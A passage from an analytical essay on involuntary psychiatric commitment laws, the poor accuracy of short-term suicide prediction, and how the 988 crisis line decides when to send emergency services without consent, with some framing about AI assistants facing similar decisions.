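Both states also let courts order treatment outside hospital, usually based on a person's history. New York's Kendra's Law, from 1999, covers people who have repeatedly stopped treatment and ended up in hospital or become violent. Court-ordered treatment outside hospital fits the argument from necessity better than a hospital hold does, because the state uses a milder power earlier. In 2020 California dropped the requirement that a person be substantially deteriorating.

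California's health department reported that hospitalizations fell by 52%, contacts with police by 41% and homelessness by 16% among people in its outpatient programme across 27 counties, according to *The Pendulum Swings from Deinstitutionalization to Expanded Civil Commitment*. These figures are less impressive because they have no comparison group. People qualify for such programmes after an unusually bad stretch, so many would have improved the next year without a court order. Participants also got more services than before, so we can't tell from these figures how much the compulsion added.

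None of these reforms would do much for Neil, the invented user from earlier who asked his assistant to help him rehome his dog. He has a flat, buys his own food and pays his bills. Grave disability standards cover people whose decline is visible in how they live, but a suicidal person may look after himself competently until his death. A law can therefore drop the imminence requirement and still miss a risk like his that builds slowly.

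### England and Wales consider "how soon"

The Mental Health Act 1983, which governs detention in England and Wales, does not expressly tell clinicians to consider when a harm might happen. An independent review led by the psychiatrist Simon Wessely concluded in 2018 that this left clinicians too much room to justify detaining someone by pointing to a harm far in the future. In its view, fear of blame made them do so too readily. It proposed a "substantial likelihood of significant harm" as the test.

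The government's draft bill of 2022 went further and would have required clinicians to consider the "nature, degree and likelihood of the harm, and how soon it would occur". This was much weaker than an American imminence threshold, because a doctor could still have detained someone over a harm that was months away if it was grave and likely enough.

Even this drew objections. Chloe Beale, a psychiatrist, told Parliament's Joint Committee on the Draft Mental Health Bill that under tighter criteria people might "have to deteriorate quite a long way" before they qualified. Another witness said that people with eating disorders already had to become incredibly sick to get any treatment. Several professionals thought the wording would change little, because hospitals were so short of beds that they already admitted people only after a catastrophic decline, though no law set that threshold.

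The committee recommended removing "how soon". They thought professionals would struggle to judge it objectively, and feared it would discourage short, early admissions that might prevent longer ones. To prevent needlessly long detentions, they preferred more frequent tribunal reviews. Ministers explained in the UK government's *Government response to the Joint Committee on the draft Mental Health Bill* that they had added the phrase because of Wessely's finding about remote harms, and promised to look at it again. The new bill of November 2024 left it out on the committee's advice, according to the Department of Health and Social Care and Ministry of Justice's *Mental Health Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes* (2024).

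Under the *Mental Health Act 2025* (2025), clinicians can detain someone for treatment only if they find that serious harm may come to the patient or another person without treatment. They must also find that treatment is necessary "given the nature, degree and likelihood of the harm", that they cannot provide it without detention, and that appropriate treatment is available. The timing of the harm is not a factor. Imminence is usually a proxy for necessity, which most of these criteria test directly.

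An emergency provision lets staff hold a patient who is already in hospital for up to six hours if serious harm may result unless they "immediately" stop the patient from leaving. The urgency applies to the staff's action, because they lose their chance to help if the patient leaves, even if the harm itself might be a week away.

Leaving out time creates a problem, because doctors still need some period in mind to judge likelihood. The government has promised guidance on interpreting "likelihood", which will probably have to reintroduce time in some form. Loose criteria can also affect some groups more than others. Arun Chopra, who led Wessely's work on the detention criteria, told the committee that Scottish data showed clinicians were more likely to see Black and mixed-race people as a risk to others. Chopra wanted stricter wording partly so that patients could challenge such judgments.

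It will be years before anyone can measure the effects. The new criteria did not come into force when the Act passed, and NHS Providers' *The Mental Health Act 2025* (2026) projects that the government will phase in the whole Act over eight to ten years.

### Does holding people in hospital protect them?

All these reforms are based on the assumption that involuntary hospitalization helps the people who receive it. The United States has about 1.2 million such hospitalizations a year, but there is little evidence on whether they help. Researchers can hardly choose patients at random to release when a doctor thinks they may die. *Taking an Evidence-Based Approach to Involuntary Psychiatric Hospitalization* discusses one randomised trial, but the trial didn't measure self-harm, and most of its participants missed some of the follow-up interviews.

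The best study so far avoids this problem by using an accident of scheduling. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) examined 16,630 evaluations in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. A relative, doctor or police officer there can start an evaluation, and police take the person to an emergency department. A physician then decides whether the person is currently a danger to themselves or others because of mental illness. If so, the hospital can hold them for up to five days, or longer with a court's approval.

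Doctors try to hold the patients at greatest risk, so comparing those they held with those they released would be misleading. But patients do not choose their doctor, because whoever is free next takes the most urgent case. Doctors also vary widely in how often they hospitalise patients. A doctor at the 5th percentile hospitalised 64% of patients, while one at the 95th hospitalised 93%.

Suppose a lenient and a strict doctor each see 1,000 similar patients, and the lenient one holds 700 while the strict one holds 800. If one more of the strict doctor's patients later dies, the 100 extra hospitalizations have led to one extra death, raising the risk of death by one percentage point for each of those 100 people. The researchers did this calculation across 424 doctors, comparing only patients who came to the same hospital on similar shifts. The result applies to patients who would be held by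 some doctors but not others. The researchers call these patients judgment calls, and they made up about 43% of the sample.

For this group, hospitalization raised deaths by suicide or overdose within three months from about 11 to about 21 in every 1,000 people. It also raised the number charged with a violent crime from about 33 to about 59 in every 1,000.

These large effects depend on two assumptions that deBoer disputes in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*. The first is that patients were assigned to doctors by chance. The researchers defend this fairly well. They left out returning patients, whom hospitals sometimes send back to the same doctor, and they found that patients' recorded characteristics did not predict whether they would get a strict doctor. Some unrecorded difference could remain, but it would have to affect which doctor a patient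 saw within a single hospital and shift.

The other assumption, that a doctor affects what happens to patients only by deciding whether to hospitalise them, is harder to defend. Emanuel and colleagues point out that a different team treats patients on the ward. That supports the assumption for patients who are admitted, but not for those sent home, for whom the emergency physician may be the last clinician they see that week. Doctors who release more people might also be better at talking to them, or at getting a relative to stay the night. If so, some of the apparent harm from hospitalisation would actually be the benefit of this help to the patients sent home. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot test this assumption directly.

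They also looked for reasons hospitalization might do harm. In the quarter after the evaluation, it reduced earnings by $1,128, about 19% of what employed patients had been earning. It also led some people who had not stayed in a homeless shelter during the previous year to enter one. Losing a job and a home could plausibly lead to both deaths and arrests. But earnings fell only among people whom the courts kept hospitalized beyond five days, while deaths also increased among those with shorter stays, so lost earnings cannot fully explain the deaths. The researchers suspected that forced treatment might also damage patients' trust in doctors or family, but their test was too imprecise to tell.

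Other research they review suggests something similar, though its methods are weaker. One study found that patients who experienced their hospitalization as coercive were more likely to attempt suicide afterwards. The coercion may have harmed them, or the most desperate patients may have resisted most and so met with more force. Another study followed people who went to California emergency departments after harming themselves and found no clear evidence that admission reduced their risk of suicide.

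The Allegheny result does not show that involuntary hospitalization is harmful in general, because it does not cover patients whom every doctor would have held, and hospitalization may have saved some of their lives. The county also hospitalizes an unusually high share of the people it evaluates, 78%, which the researchers link partly to a 2012 shooting at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital. Where doctors admit only the most desperate, as the English witnesses described, borderline patients would be much sicker and might do better in hospital. Still, the patients a looser standard adds are borderline ones, so the study is a serious warning to any place that already detains people as freely as Allegheny County.

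The study should also lower expectations about what legal wording can do. Every doctor in it applied the same Pennsylvania test of present danger, yet one hospitalised 11% of patients and 46 doctors hospitalised everyone they saw. The variation is even wider between states. Emergency detentions between 2011 and 2018 ranged from 29 per 100,000 people in Connecticut to 966 in Florida, though some of that gap may come from differences in how states keep records.

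The study compared a hospital stay with going home and a referral to outpatient care. Everyone in both groups had already reached an emergency department, usually with a police escort, so the study cannot show whether a direct question or a call from a sister weeks earlier would have kept them from ending up there.

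## Can clinicians tell when suicide is imminent?

The wide disagreement among Allegheny County's doctors is probably due partly to temperament and to how cautious each hospital is. But a test of present danger also requires doctors to predict the near future, which suicide researchers have found extremely hard. Researchers have studied for decades who is likely to die by suicide, but they have only recently begun to study when those deaths are likely to occur.

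### How soon is "imminent"?

Clinicians have no agreed definition of imminent suicide risk. *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* defines it as an acute risk of suicide within hours or days. *Exploring the Objective Signs of Imminent Suicide Risk in Psychiatric In-patients* used a much wider window. It reviewed the records of 18 people who died by suicide during a hospital stay, and treated what staff had observed in their last 14 days as signs of imminent risk. Helpline staff interviewed for *Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People* had no firm consensus either, and gave their own definitions, typically a plan with a time attached.

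Clinicians can disagree about whether a patient who seems safe tonight but may not be safe next weekend is at imminent risk.

The forensic psychiatrist Robert Simon made a more basic objection in 2006, when he called the short-term prediction of suicide an illusion. He argued that no known risk factor predicts when a patient will make an attempt, so calling an attempt "imminent" assumes knowledge of its timing that nobody has. A psychiatrist may have excellent reasons to worry about a patient without knowing whether an attempt is days or months away.

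Simon's objection was about timing. Most of the research instead tries to predict who will die by suicide over the following months or years. That should be easier, but the results are still poor.

### Predicting who will die

Alex Pokorny ran the classic study of suicide prediction at a Veterans Administration hospital in Houston. He rated 4,800 consecutive psychiatric patients on most of the measures that earlier researchers had linked to suicide, and classed 803 of them as high risk. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) reports that after five years, 30 of the 803 had died by suicide, as had 37 of the other 3,997.

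The patients Pokorny classed as high-risk were about four times as likely to die by suicide as the others, so his measures had some predictive value. But 96% of those high-risk patients did not die by suicide, and more than half of the suicides were among patients he had classed as lower risk. He tried single items, combined scores and a series of statistical formulas, and concluded in *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* (1983) that nobody could yet identify which patients would die by suicide. False alarms concerned him more than missed cases, and he could have tolerated a test that found only half of the future suicides if it flagged nobody else.

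Better data have not changed the pattern much. Nielssen and colleagues describe a later study of 53,769 US soldiers after discharge from psychiatric hospitals, which used detailed personnel records and artificial intelligence methods. The 5% of soldiers the model ranked highest had 22 times the risk of suicide. Even so, only 1.3% of them died by suicide within a year, and nearly half of the deaths were in the low-risk group.

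Franklin and colleagues pooled 365 studies from five decades in *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017). Prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome they studied, and it had not improved over that time. These findings are a little unfair to clinicians, because the studies rarely tested several risk factors together, and no competent psychiatrist relies on just one.

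Clinicians' own judgement has not been much better, though. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) reviews a meta-analysis of clinicians' predictions about patients leaving hospital. About 80% of the patients clinicians rated as high risk did not later harm themselves. Of all the patients who did harm themselves, clinicians had rated 70% as not at risk.

*Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 statistical models covering more than 14 million people. Most of the models scored 0.80 or higher on overall accuracy, which researchers usually consider good. Yet in most of them, no more than one in a hundred of the people flagged as likely to die by suicide did so. Both results can be true because suicide is so rare that even a model with high overall accuracy can flag far more people who will not die by suicide than people who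 will.

### A worked example

The positive predictive value of a test is the share of the people it flags who go on to have the outcome. It depends on three numbers:

- The base rate is how common the outcome is in the group.
- Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the test flags.
- Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom the test correctly leaves alone.

Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) pooled 53 studies totaling 35 million records in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*. For suicide, they put sensitivity at 45%, specificity at 95% and the base rate at 0.7% over one year. In a group of 20,000 patients, those figures give the following result.

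| | Die by suicide within a year | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 63 | 993 | 1,056 |
| Not flagged | 77 | 18,867 | 18,944 |
| Total | 140 | 19,860 | 20,000 |

The positive predictive value is 63 out of 1,056, or about 6%. As a formula:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

= (0.45 × 0.007) ÷ [(0.45 × 0.007) + (0.05 × 0.993)] ≈ 0.06

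The test mistakenly flags only 5% of the 19,860 people who will not die by suicide, but that is still 993 people, compared with 63 correct flags. It also misses 77 of the 140 deaths. A doctor who told all the unflagged patients that they would survive the year would be right 99.6% of the time, only slightly more often than a doctor who told all 20,000 patients the same thing, who would be right 99.3% of the time.

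Even a much better test would produce mostly false alarms in a low-risk group. Teismann and colleagues quote a calculation by Bryan for a scale with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In a group with a suicide rate of one in five, 96% of its flags would be correct, but in the US population as a whole, only 1.3% would be.

Whether 6% is too low depends on the response, as Tobriner said when he compared warnings with detention. It would be worthwhile for a nurse to make sixteen unneeded phone calls for each one that reaches the right person, but sixteen unneeded detentions would be unacceptable. Nielssen and colleagues add that if a mild form of help is safe and effective enough to give to hundreds of people who turn out not to need it, a health service will struggle to explain why it withheld that help from the 77.

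### NICE's advice against risk scales

In *Self-harm* (2022), the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidance for England, told staff not to use risk tools or scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who goes home. It also told them not to sort patients into low, medium and high risk for these purposes, and instead to concentrate on what the person needs.

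A low-risk rating from a clinician should give little reassurance. A University of Nottingham document cites a national inquiry into suicides between 2009 and 2019. In 46% of the cases, the person had been in contact with mental health services in the week before death, and services had rated 80% of those people as low risk. This doesn't prove that staff were careless, because if clinicians rate most patients as low risk, most deaths will be among those patients unless the ratings are very accurate.

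In *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026) think NICE went further than its evidence allowed. NICE's review included just two studies, and neither tested whether using a risk tool changes the number of deaths. The committee relied mainly on its members' experience and saw no need to recommend further research. In 2025 NHS England extended the advice to all mental health patients without a new review. The US Department of Veterans Affairs and Department of Defense were more cautious in 2024. They kept screening as part of routine care and said the effect of prediction models on suicide rates was still unknown.

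Fazel helped develop some of the disputed tools, as the article discloses, but the criticism of NICE's evidence seems fair. There is also a practical case for ranking patients, because services can't give everyone intensive care and clinicians often choose who gets it by instinct. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, the 5% of mental health visits with the highest scores accounted for 48% of subsequent suicide deaths. A manager with 50 places on a follow-up programme might reasonably want a list of the highest-scoring patients, even though only 0.26% of such patients in the study died by suicide within 90 days.

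The tools are mostly unproven. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) covers 167 models. Researchers had tested only 14 of them on data from outside the original study, and five of those performed well. A good model of this kind might give a doctor an accurate and useful estimate that a patient has a 2% chance of dying by suicide within a year, but the doctor couldn't decide from that estimate whether to let her go home tonight.

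NICE still expects staff to assess urgency. Emergency staff should establish quickly "whether there is immediate concern about the person's safety". In general practice, a referral becomes a priority when distress is "rising, high or sustained", or when suicidal intent is increasing. Clinicians can judge this by finding out how the person is now and how that compares with last week. They don't need a forecast to recognise an emergency when a patient says that she means to die tonight and has begun to prepare. Prediction is difficult for the much larger number of people who give no such sign.

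### Why a shorter window makes prediction worse

A psychiatrist deciding whether to admit someone wants to know the risk of suicide over the next few hours or days. Fewer people die by suicide in a day than in a year, so the shorter period has a lower base rate, which lowers the positive predictive value. If a patient flagged as high-risk dies by suicide three months later, the prediction counts as correct over a year but as a false alarm over a week.

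Teismann and colleagues modelled the effect for people just discharged from psychiatric hospitals, who are at unusually high risk. They assumed a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 79%, both taken from an earlier meta-analysis.

| Time window | Patients who die by suicide in that window | False alarms for each correct flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.48% | about 77 |
| 3 months | 0.28% | about 135 |
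| 1 month | 0.17% | about 220 |
| 1 week | 0.06% | about 660 |
| 1 day | 0.008% | about 4,600 |

The last row is a rough estimate because nobody has measured the daily rate directly. The model also assumes that the same test performs equally well over every time window, which may be too pessimistic. A sign that appeared only in the last hours of someone's life would predict suicide within a day far better than a history of depression would.

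Suppose a hospital wanted just one in ten of its one-day warnings to be correct. At a base rate of 0.008%, the warning sign would need to be nearly 1,400 times as common among patients who die by suicide that day as among everyone else. The equivalent figure was about 10 for the algorithms that Spittal and colleagues reviewed.

Few people have looked for such a sign, so nobody can say with confidence that none exists. Only 1% of the analyses in Franklin and colleagues' review used windows shorter than 30 days, according to *A Pilot Study Using Frequent Inpatient Assessments of Suicidal Thinking*. Three of the 53 studies in the 2025 review used a window of 30 days, and none reported a shorter one. Glenn and Nock (2014), in *Improving the Short-Term Prediction of Suicidal Behavior*, wrote that "surprisingly little is known" about the subject after decades of research on risk factors. Simon's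 "illusion" therefore fairly describes what clinicians could do when he wrote, but the research doesn't establish that short-term prediction will always be impossible.

### How quickly a crisis can develop

Researchers track suicidal thoughts with phone diaries, in which people answer short questions several times a day. Diary studies have found large swings in the same person's thoughts, often within hours, so a careful assessment made in the morning may be out of date by evening. In one such study, *Examination of Real-Time Fluctuations in Suicidal Ideation and Its Risk Factors* (2017), Kleiman, Turner and colleagues followed 54 adults who had attempted suicide in the past year. The participants answered about two and a half times a day for 28 days. A second group of 36 psychiatric inpatients did the same during their hospital stay.

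The step from thinking to acting can be even quicker. In 2009 Deisenhammer and colleagues reported that many of the suicide attempts they studied followed only minutes of deliberation. In surveys that Teismann and colleagues cite, between 11% and 17% of people who had attempted suicide said they had neither suicidal thoughts nor a plan beforehand.

These accounts are recollections of a crisis, and people may date the decision from its last few minutes and leave out months of despair. If so, the two kinds of evidence are compatible. Someone like Neil, the invented user with the dog and the list of passwords, might decline for six weeks in ways anyone could see and then decide on suicide in fifteen minutes. An imminence threshold directs attention to those fifteen minutes, which outsiders are least likely to witness.

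Many people also conceal their suicidal thoughts. Teismann and colleagues estimate that roughly 50% to 60% of suicidal people tell nobody.

A denial of suicidal thoughts does indicate lower risk. The same review describes a study of more than 80,000 patients who filled in a questionnaire asking how often they had recently thought about being dead or harming themselves. About 1 in 3,000 of those who answered "not at all" died by suicide during the study, compared with about 10 in 3,000 of those who said nearly every day. But if ten times as many people give the first answer as the second, the two groups will have the same number of deaths. Many of the people who die by suicide can therefore have denied suicidal thoughts when last asked.

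### Rules that require stated intent

Some rules permit action only after a person says they intend to die soon. If half of suicidal people tell nobody, such a rule can reach at most about half of them. It will also miss people who speak openly about their despair but have not yet decided to die, since they may have stopped talking by the time they decide.

An assessment of imminence can also identify the right person but get the timing wrong, because suicidal intent can change within hours. Someone who writes at midnight that she will not live until morning may feel quite different when a responder arrives at eight. Another person may truthfully say at lunch that he has no plans to kill himself, then form one that evening.

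An AI assistant has an advantage over a psychiatrist who sees the patient every two weeks, because it may be talking with the patient during the crisis. But only responses within the conversation are fast enough to use that advantage. Even a Trusted Contact review that took less than an hour could come too late for a crisis that lasts 15 minutes.

A stated plan is still an excellent reason to act. But requiring one before doing anything is a mistake, because it treats everyone who has not stated a plan as safe.

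### The case for short-term prediction

Some researchers think the field has been studying the wrong signs. A history of self-harm or a diagnosis of depression helps identify who is at risk, but not when, because it doesn't change from day to day. These researchers instead look for changes that occur shortly before a suicidal crisis. *Suicide Prevention in Youth* describes a growing effort to find what is different about the last 24 hours before an adolescent becomes suicidal. Clinicians have long watched adults for panic, agitation and severe insomnia for the same reason.

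The psychiatrist Igor Galynker has proposed a distinct condition, the suicide crisis syndrome, to describe the acute mental state that comes before a suicide attempt. Its main feature is a frantic sense of being trapped. The others are severe emotional disturbance, loss of control over one's thoughts, a highly agitated state and sudden withdrawal from other people. A clinician could notice all of these in a patient who denies any wish to die, so the diagnosis would not depend on the patient disclosing suicidal thoughts. Teismann and colleagues think suicidal syndromes, like clinical judgement and machine learning, are not yet accurate enough for decisions about individuals.

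National records partly answer Simon. *Variations in Suicide Risk and Risk Factors After Hospitalization for Depression* used Finnish registers from 1996 to 2017 to study the first few days after discharge. Severe depression, a current suicide attempt and being male were among the factors that each raised the risk of suicide in those days two- to fivefold. Clinicians therefore do know something about very short-term risk, but a fivefold increase is far smaller than a 1,400-fold one.

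The most active work uses frequent data from phones and watches. *The Application of AI to Ecological Momentary Assessment Data in Suicide Research*, a 2025 review, found 12 studies that had applied AI to phone diaries. They reported accuracy as the area under the curve, the chance that a model scores a random person who has the outcome higher than a random person who does not. A coin toss would score 0.5, and these models averaged between 0.71 and 0.89. Sensitivity ranged from 64% to 81% and specificity from 73% to 86%. Even a model with the highest sensitivity and the highest specificity in those ranges would flag people with the outcome only about six times as often as people without it, which is no better than the older algorithms.

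Much of this research predicts suicidal thoughts, and it is easy to read too much into its successes. *Position paper on symbiotic intelligence in healthcare* describes one study in which young adults from sexual and gender minorities answered questions twice a day for 25 days. Models built on their answers predicted short-term suicidal thoughts with an area under the curve of about 0.80. But among people who often have suicidal thoughts, the base rate on any given day is high, so a moderately good model can be right much of the time. Deaths are so much rarer that the same model, if used to predict them, would be wrong about nearly everyone it flagged.

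The studies are also small, and some demand a great deal from participants. For *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models*, Jacobucci, Shao and colleagues (2026) recruited 79 adults with recent suicidal thoughts or behaviour. For 28 days, software captured their screens every five seconds whenever they used their phones. People who agree to that are probably more willing than most to be honest about how they feel, and the study is far too small and short to support conclusions about deaths.

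Prediction has worked best in groups where suicide attempts are already common. *Prediction of suicide attempts* compared several sources of information about patients who had come to an emergency department. Its best one-month model identified the quarter of patients at highest risk, of whom 30.7% attempted suicide within the month, accounting for 64.8% of all attempts. These figures imply that about 12% of all the patients made an attempt that month, and this very high base rate explains most of the model's success. The model flagged patients who made an attempt only about three times as often as those who did not.

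In the same study, patients' own answers predicted attempts over the next month better than their medical records did, with an area under the curve of 0.76 against 0.71. A short version that combined 20 questions with a score from the records predicted attempts as well as the full set of information. These patients had already reached a hospital, where someone could question them. An assistant could ask similar questions of people who have told no one else, but nobody has yet shown that their answers would predict attempts as well.

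## How do crisis lines decide when to send help without consent?

A crisis line counsellor has less information than a hospital psychiatrist. The counsellor can't see the caller, who may not give a name and may not call back if the line drops. A chatbot is in much the same position, which makes crisis line counsellors its closest human counterpart.

The main American crisis line is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, which connects people by phone, text or chat to more than 200 local centres. It replaced an older number in July 2022 and had received 23.3 million contacts by March 2026, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026). Crisis lines have called it "active rescue" when they send police, an ambulance or other emergency services to someone without their consent.

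### From the first question to the police

The network wrote its rules on sending emergency services because centres had been doing too little. In 2003 and 2004, researchers listening to calls at 13 American centres heard 33 in which a suicide attempt was under way. Counsellors sent emergency services in six. Practice also varied widely, with one centre in a 2007 sample sending emergency services on 0.5% of its calls and another on 8.5%. Drapeau (2024), in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, recounts this history. He directs research at Vibrant Emotional Health, the nonprofit that runs 988.

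The network adopted a policy on imminent risk in 2010. 988 Lifeline sets out the current rules in its *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy*, last revised in June 2024, and in a guide to that policy, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*.

Counsellors must ask everyone whether they have thought about suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. The guide suggests asking within about five minutes, or five to seven messages in a text conversation. If the person has had suicidal thoughts, the counsellor explores four things:

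- **Desire:** hopelessness, psychological pain, or a feeling of being trapped or alone.
- **Intent:** a plan, preparations, or a statement that the person means to die.
- **Capability:** past attempts, intoxication, severe anxiety, or access to what the plan requires.
- **Buffers:** whatever holds the person back, such as reasons for living, plans for the future or someone close by.

Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016) write in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* that suicidal desire is fairly common and does not signal imminent risk by itself. They add that buffers may determine whether the risk is imminent if the person also has either intent or capability, but may make no difference if all three are present. At the time, they knew of no study testing whether this scheme identifies people at imminent risk.

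The guide defines risk as imminent when the counsellor sees "a close temporal connection" between the person's present state and actions that could lead to suicide. Without urgent action, the person would probably seriously harm or kill themselves "in the very near future". The guide does not specify a number of hours. Drapeau accepts that two counsellors may judge the same call differently, and he wants the network to say what it means by a very short time.

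When counsellors find that a caller is at imminent risk, they usually try other ways to keep the caller safe before sending the police. Suppose a woman tells a counsellor that she means to die tonight and could do it. The counsellor first tries to agree with her on a way to make the night safer, such as having her sister come and stay. If she agrees and the danger falls, nobody sends emergency services, although she met the definition of imminent risk when the call began. If that isn't enough, the counsellor looks for the least invasive step that would keep her safe, such as a visit from a mobile crisis team of mental health workers. The counsellor sends emergency services without her consent only if she remains unwilling or unable to protect herself, or if an attempt is already under way, and in those cases the policy requires it.

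The policy therefore combines an imminence threshold with a necessity test, much as Sprecher did in *Lessard* when he required that danger be immediate and commitment be a last resort. The threshold applies only to the most coercive step, so counsellors can ask about suicide, listen, or help someone write a safety plan without any sign of imminent danger.

Centres must also have a supervisor available at all hours. Ideally, the supervisor approves a request for emergency services before the counsellor makes it. A supervisor then reviews every such case, ideally within 72 hours, and considers whether something less invasive would have worked.

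### What counsellors did on 491 calls

In a study by Gould and colleagues, 132 counsellors at eight centres filled in a form after every call in which they had thought, at any point, that the caller was at imminent risk. They reported 491 such calls over nine months in 2012.

On 76.4% of the calls, the caller agreed to at least one step, such as following a safety plan or accepting a follow-up call. Counsellors sent emergency services with the caller's agreement on 19.1% of calls and without it on 24.6%. More than half of the calls ended without emergency services. Under a rule to send them whenever risk seemed imminent, counsellors would have done so on another 278 calls.

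A suicide attempt was already under way on 99 of the calls. Counsellors sent emergency services on 77% of these, compared with 38% in a study from before the policy, so the policy probably corrected some of the earlier neglect. Even on these calls, nearly a third of callers agreed to have help sent.

Counsellors acted without consent on 54% of calls with people who did not engage well, compared with 18% of calls with people who did. Counsellors find it hard to feel reassured about someone who says little, or to make a plan with them. Some of these callers were also in greater danger, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for whether an attempt was in progress and for several other factors.

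As with the doctors in Allegheny County, the outcome also depended partly on who was on duty. Volunteers acted without consent on 43% of their calls and paid staff on 24%, though the two groups' callers did not have noticeably different risk profiles. Volunteers averaged under seven hours a week on the phones, compared with more than 28 for paid staff, and the researchers suspect that practice gives counsellors confidence and more ways to respond.

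The study can't show which counsellors were right, because the researchers did not define "imminent" for them and could not ethically follow up with the callers. A volunteer who sent the police may have saved a caller whom a less cautious colleague would have left at risk.

### How often 988 sends help

Drapeau gives figures for two groups of centres that reported on their calls at various times between June 2019 and September 2023. Together they answered about 3.1 million calls.

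| What happened | Calls | Share of all calls |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency services sent with consent | 26,904 | 0.9% |
| Emergency services sent without consent | 23,683 | 0.8% |
| Emergency services sent, but person not found | 7,629 | 0.2% |
| All calls on which centres sent emergency services | 58,216 | 1.9% |

These are the latest figures for a large part of the network, but they are rough because centres chose whether to report, many dropped out, and not all of them recorded cases the same way. CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?* puts the rate of involuntary rescue at around 1%, which is consistent with these figures if some of the people nobody could find had not agreed to be helped either.

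988 has often received close to 700,000 contacts a month since late 2025. If the older rate still holds, and applies to texts and chats as well as calls, 988 sends emergency services without consent about 5,000 times a month.

The 1% figure is also less reassuring to a suicidal person than it sounds, because it includes everyone who calls 988 for any reason. Among callers whom counsellors judge to be at imminent risk, the rate was about a quarter in the 2012 study and slightly lower in Drapeau's data. This higher rate is more relevant to someone who plans to tell the counsellor that they mean to die tonight.

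### Crisis care that depends on consent

Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) calls for an end to interventions without consent. The report, from a peer-support line for transgender people, draws mainly on the experiences of people who have sought help. It recommends public funding for "non-punitive, consent-driven crisis care" and openness with callers about what the lines may do. Other critics think 988 has changed its language more than its conduct. The 2022 policy revision removed the term "active rescue", but Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America that in practice the new version was "not that different".

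Both sides accept that sending help without consent can do harm. The network's earlier policy made involuntary rescue a last resort because such a rescue may stigmatise and traumatise people and discourage them from seeking help again. But 988 Lifeline (2024) holds that its primary mission is to prevent suicide among the people who contact it, and that it must therefore act when someone is at imminent risk and no gentler plan is possible.

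The deeper disagreement is about what a refusal means. People who call a suicide line are usually ambivalent about dying, and suicidal intent can fade within hours, so a refusal may not be a settled choice. If the intent might fade, that is a good reason to keep the caller alive while it might. A supporter of consent could reply that a counsellor can still persuade an ambivalent caller, and that callers will stop being honest if honesty brings the police. In the monitored calls from 2003 and 2004, eight of the 33 people with an attempt under way changed their minds. But in 19 of the 33 cases, the listeners noticed nothing that reduced the danger, so relying on conversation alone carries a serious risk.

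Whether a crisis line sends help sometimes depends in practice on whether the caller is anonymous. In *Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People*, helpline staff said they informed emergency services if a caller had shared their details, and some were uneasy about calling the police. Callers to such a line can in effect withhold consent by not giving an address.

### Harm, fear and lives saved

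There is very little direct evidence about what happens after the police arrive. Saltz and Leibowicz report concerns about police violence but not how often it occurs. The Allegheny study is relevant because the police may take a person to hospital, and the study found that involuntary hospitalization appeared to roughly double deaths among patients whose need for it was borderline. Someone whose attempt is under way is a very different case, and the study gives no reason to withhold an ambulance from them.

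Fear of coercion is much better documented. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults by the Pew Charitable Trusts and Ipsos, which Drapeau cites, 41% worried that using 988 would bring law enforcement, 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital, and 23% that they would end up in jail (people could give more than one answer). Contacts have risen by nearly 50% in two years, so fear has not stopped 988 from growing. But neither the poll nor call records show how many people in a crisis decided against calling.

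The calls themselves seem to help substantially. For *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 437 suicidal callers, on average 13 days after their calls in 2020 and 2021. Almost 98% said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves, at least a little. The sample included serious cases, since about half had made an earlier attempt and more than 40% had wanted to die more than they wanted to live.

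People who agree to an interview may be more satisfied than those who don't, and nobody can know what they would have done without the call. Some of the details are still useful. Callers gave better reports when the counsellor listened well and worked through problems with them. Those who had made a plan for a future crisis were more likely to say that the call had done a lot to stop them. A referral to mental health services made no detectable difference to any outcome.

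But counsellors did not invite callers who needed emergency services to take part. The 88.1% therefore covers people whom counsellors helped by talking, and it isn't evidence that active rescue saves lives. Research on other lines also focuses on the effects of talking. A 2012 survey of people who had contacted Samaritans, a British helpline, found that they felt less alone and more hopeful afterwards. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* reviews nine studies of telephone lines, all of which found less suicidal distress after the call.

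There is also some evidence on whether 988 reduces deaths. Between July 2022 and December 2024, 35,529 Americans aged 15 to 34 died by suicide, 11% fewer than the 39,901 that researchers had projected from earlier trends, according to AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026). Deaths were 18.2% below projection in the states where answered calls rose most and 10.6% below in the states with low uptake. We would expect that difference if 988 was saving lives, but the large gap in low-uptake states suggests that something else was also reducing deaths, or that the projection was too high. Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Launch of 988 hotline linked with drop in suicide deaths among teens* (2026) notes that the researchers could not say that 988 was the only cause.

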